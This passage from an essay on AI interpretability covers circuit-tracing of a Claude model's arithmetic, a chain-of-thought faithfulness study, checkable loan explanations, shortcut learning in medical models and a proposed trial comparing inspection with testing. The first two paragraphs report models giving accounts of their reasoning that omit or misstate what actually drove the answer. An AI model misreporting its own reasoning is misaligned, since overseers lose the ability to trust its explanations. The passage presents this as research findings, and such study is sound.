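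In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published one of the most detailed attempts to trace how a language model produces its outputs. They found that when one of Anthropic's Claude models added 36 and 59, one internal pathway estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the school method of carrying the 1. Their technique gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

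Many language models write out reasoning before they answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether this text reveals what influenced the answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's choice. The hint appeared in the written reasoning in 25 percent of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek R1. Newer models have replaced both, so the percentages may no longer apply, but the experiment shows that plausible reasoning can omit an influence that changed the answer.

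Stated reasoning can still be useful when someone can check it independently. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a program that rejects a loan and explains that it would have approved it if the applicant earned $5,000 more. A conventional checker can compare that explanation with the lender's policy and block the decision if the two conflict. Bloomfield and Rushby also warn that developers can manipulate such explanations. The shuttle has no equivalent policy to check "no person ahead" against.

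### Counting the cases

The dispute would be easier to settle if people counted the cases in which knowledge of a mechanism predicted a failure that the test record had missed, and compared them with the cases in which it misled. Medicine supplies several of the first kind:

- A network that looked for pneumonia in X-rays had learned to use the word "portable", which marks images from a type of mobile machine. *Explainable AI in Healthcare* reports that the study covered 158,323 X-rays from three institutions.
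- A model that predicted deaths in intensive care relied partly on visits by a priest, according to *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* Its predictions could go wrong if visiting habits changed.
- A Covid detector had learned to use the space above patients' shoulders. Vandenburgh describes how researchers used heatmaps to find such features, combined healthy lungs with backgrounds from Covid patients, and found that the detector did worse on the resulting images.

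The theory behind drastic breast surgery and ProPublica's model of COMPAS belong on the other side. Inspection can also condemn a component that works. In an example from Vandenburgh, a model has to report whether x is 0 or 1, and it also receives an irrelevant number y, which is 0 or 1 too. It calculates

z = x + 0.3xy

and reports 1 if z is above 0.5. When x and y are both 1, an explanation would correctly show that y affected z, and an inspector might reject the model for using irrelevant information. Yet z is 0 whenever x is 0 and at least 1 whenever x is 1, so the model is always right.

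A count of published cases would probably favour inspection, because researchers publish the shortcuts they find but seldom report inspections that found nothing in a component that later failed. Testing at another hospital can also expose a shortcut, so a case should count in favour of inspection only if inspection revealed something that such a test would have missed.

A fairer trial would ask teams to predict where a component would fail before anyone ran it in a new hospital or town. One team would receive the component's test record, and another would receive the same record and the best available account of the component's mechanism. A third team could receive a false account, to show whether any advantage came from the explanation's content. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* used a similar control when it gave doctors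 scrambled explanations without telling them, though in only 10 cases. The proposed trial would need many more than 10 components, and it would have to count false alarms as well as correct predictions.
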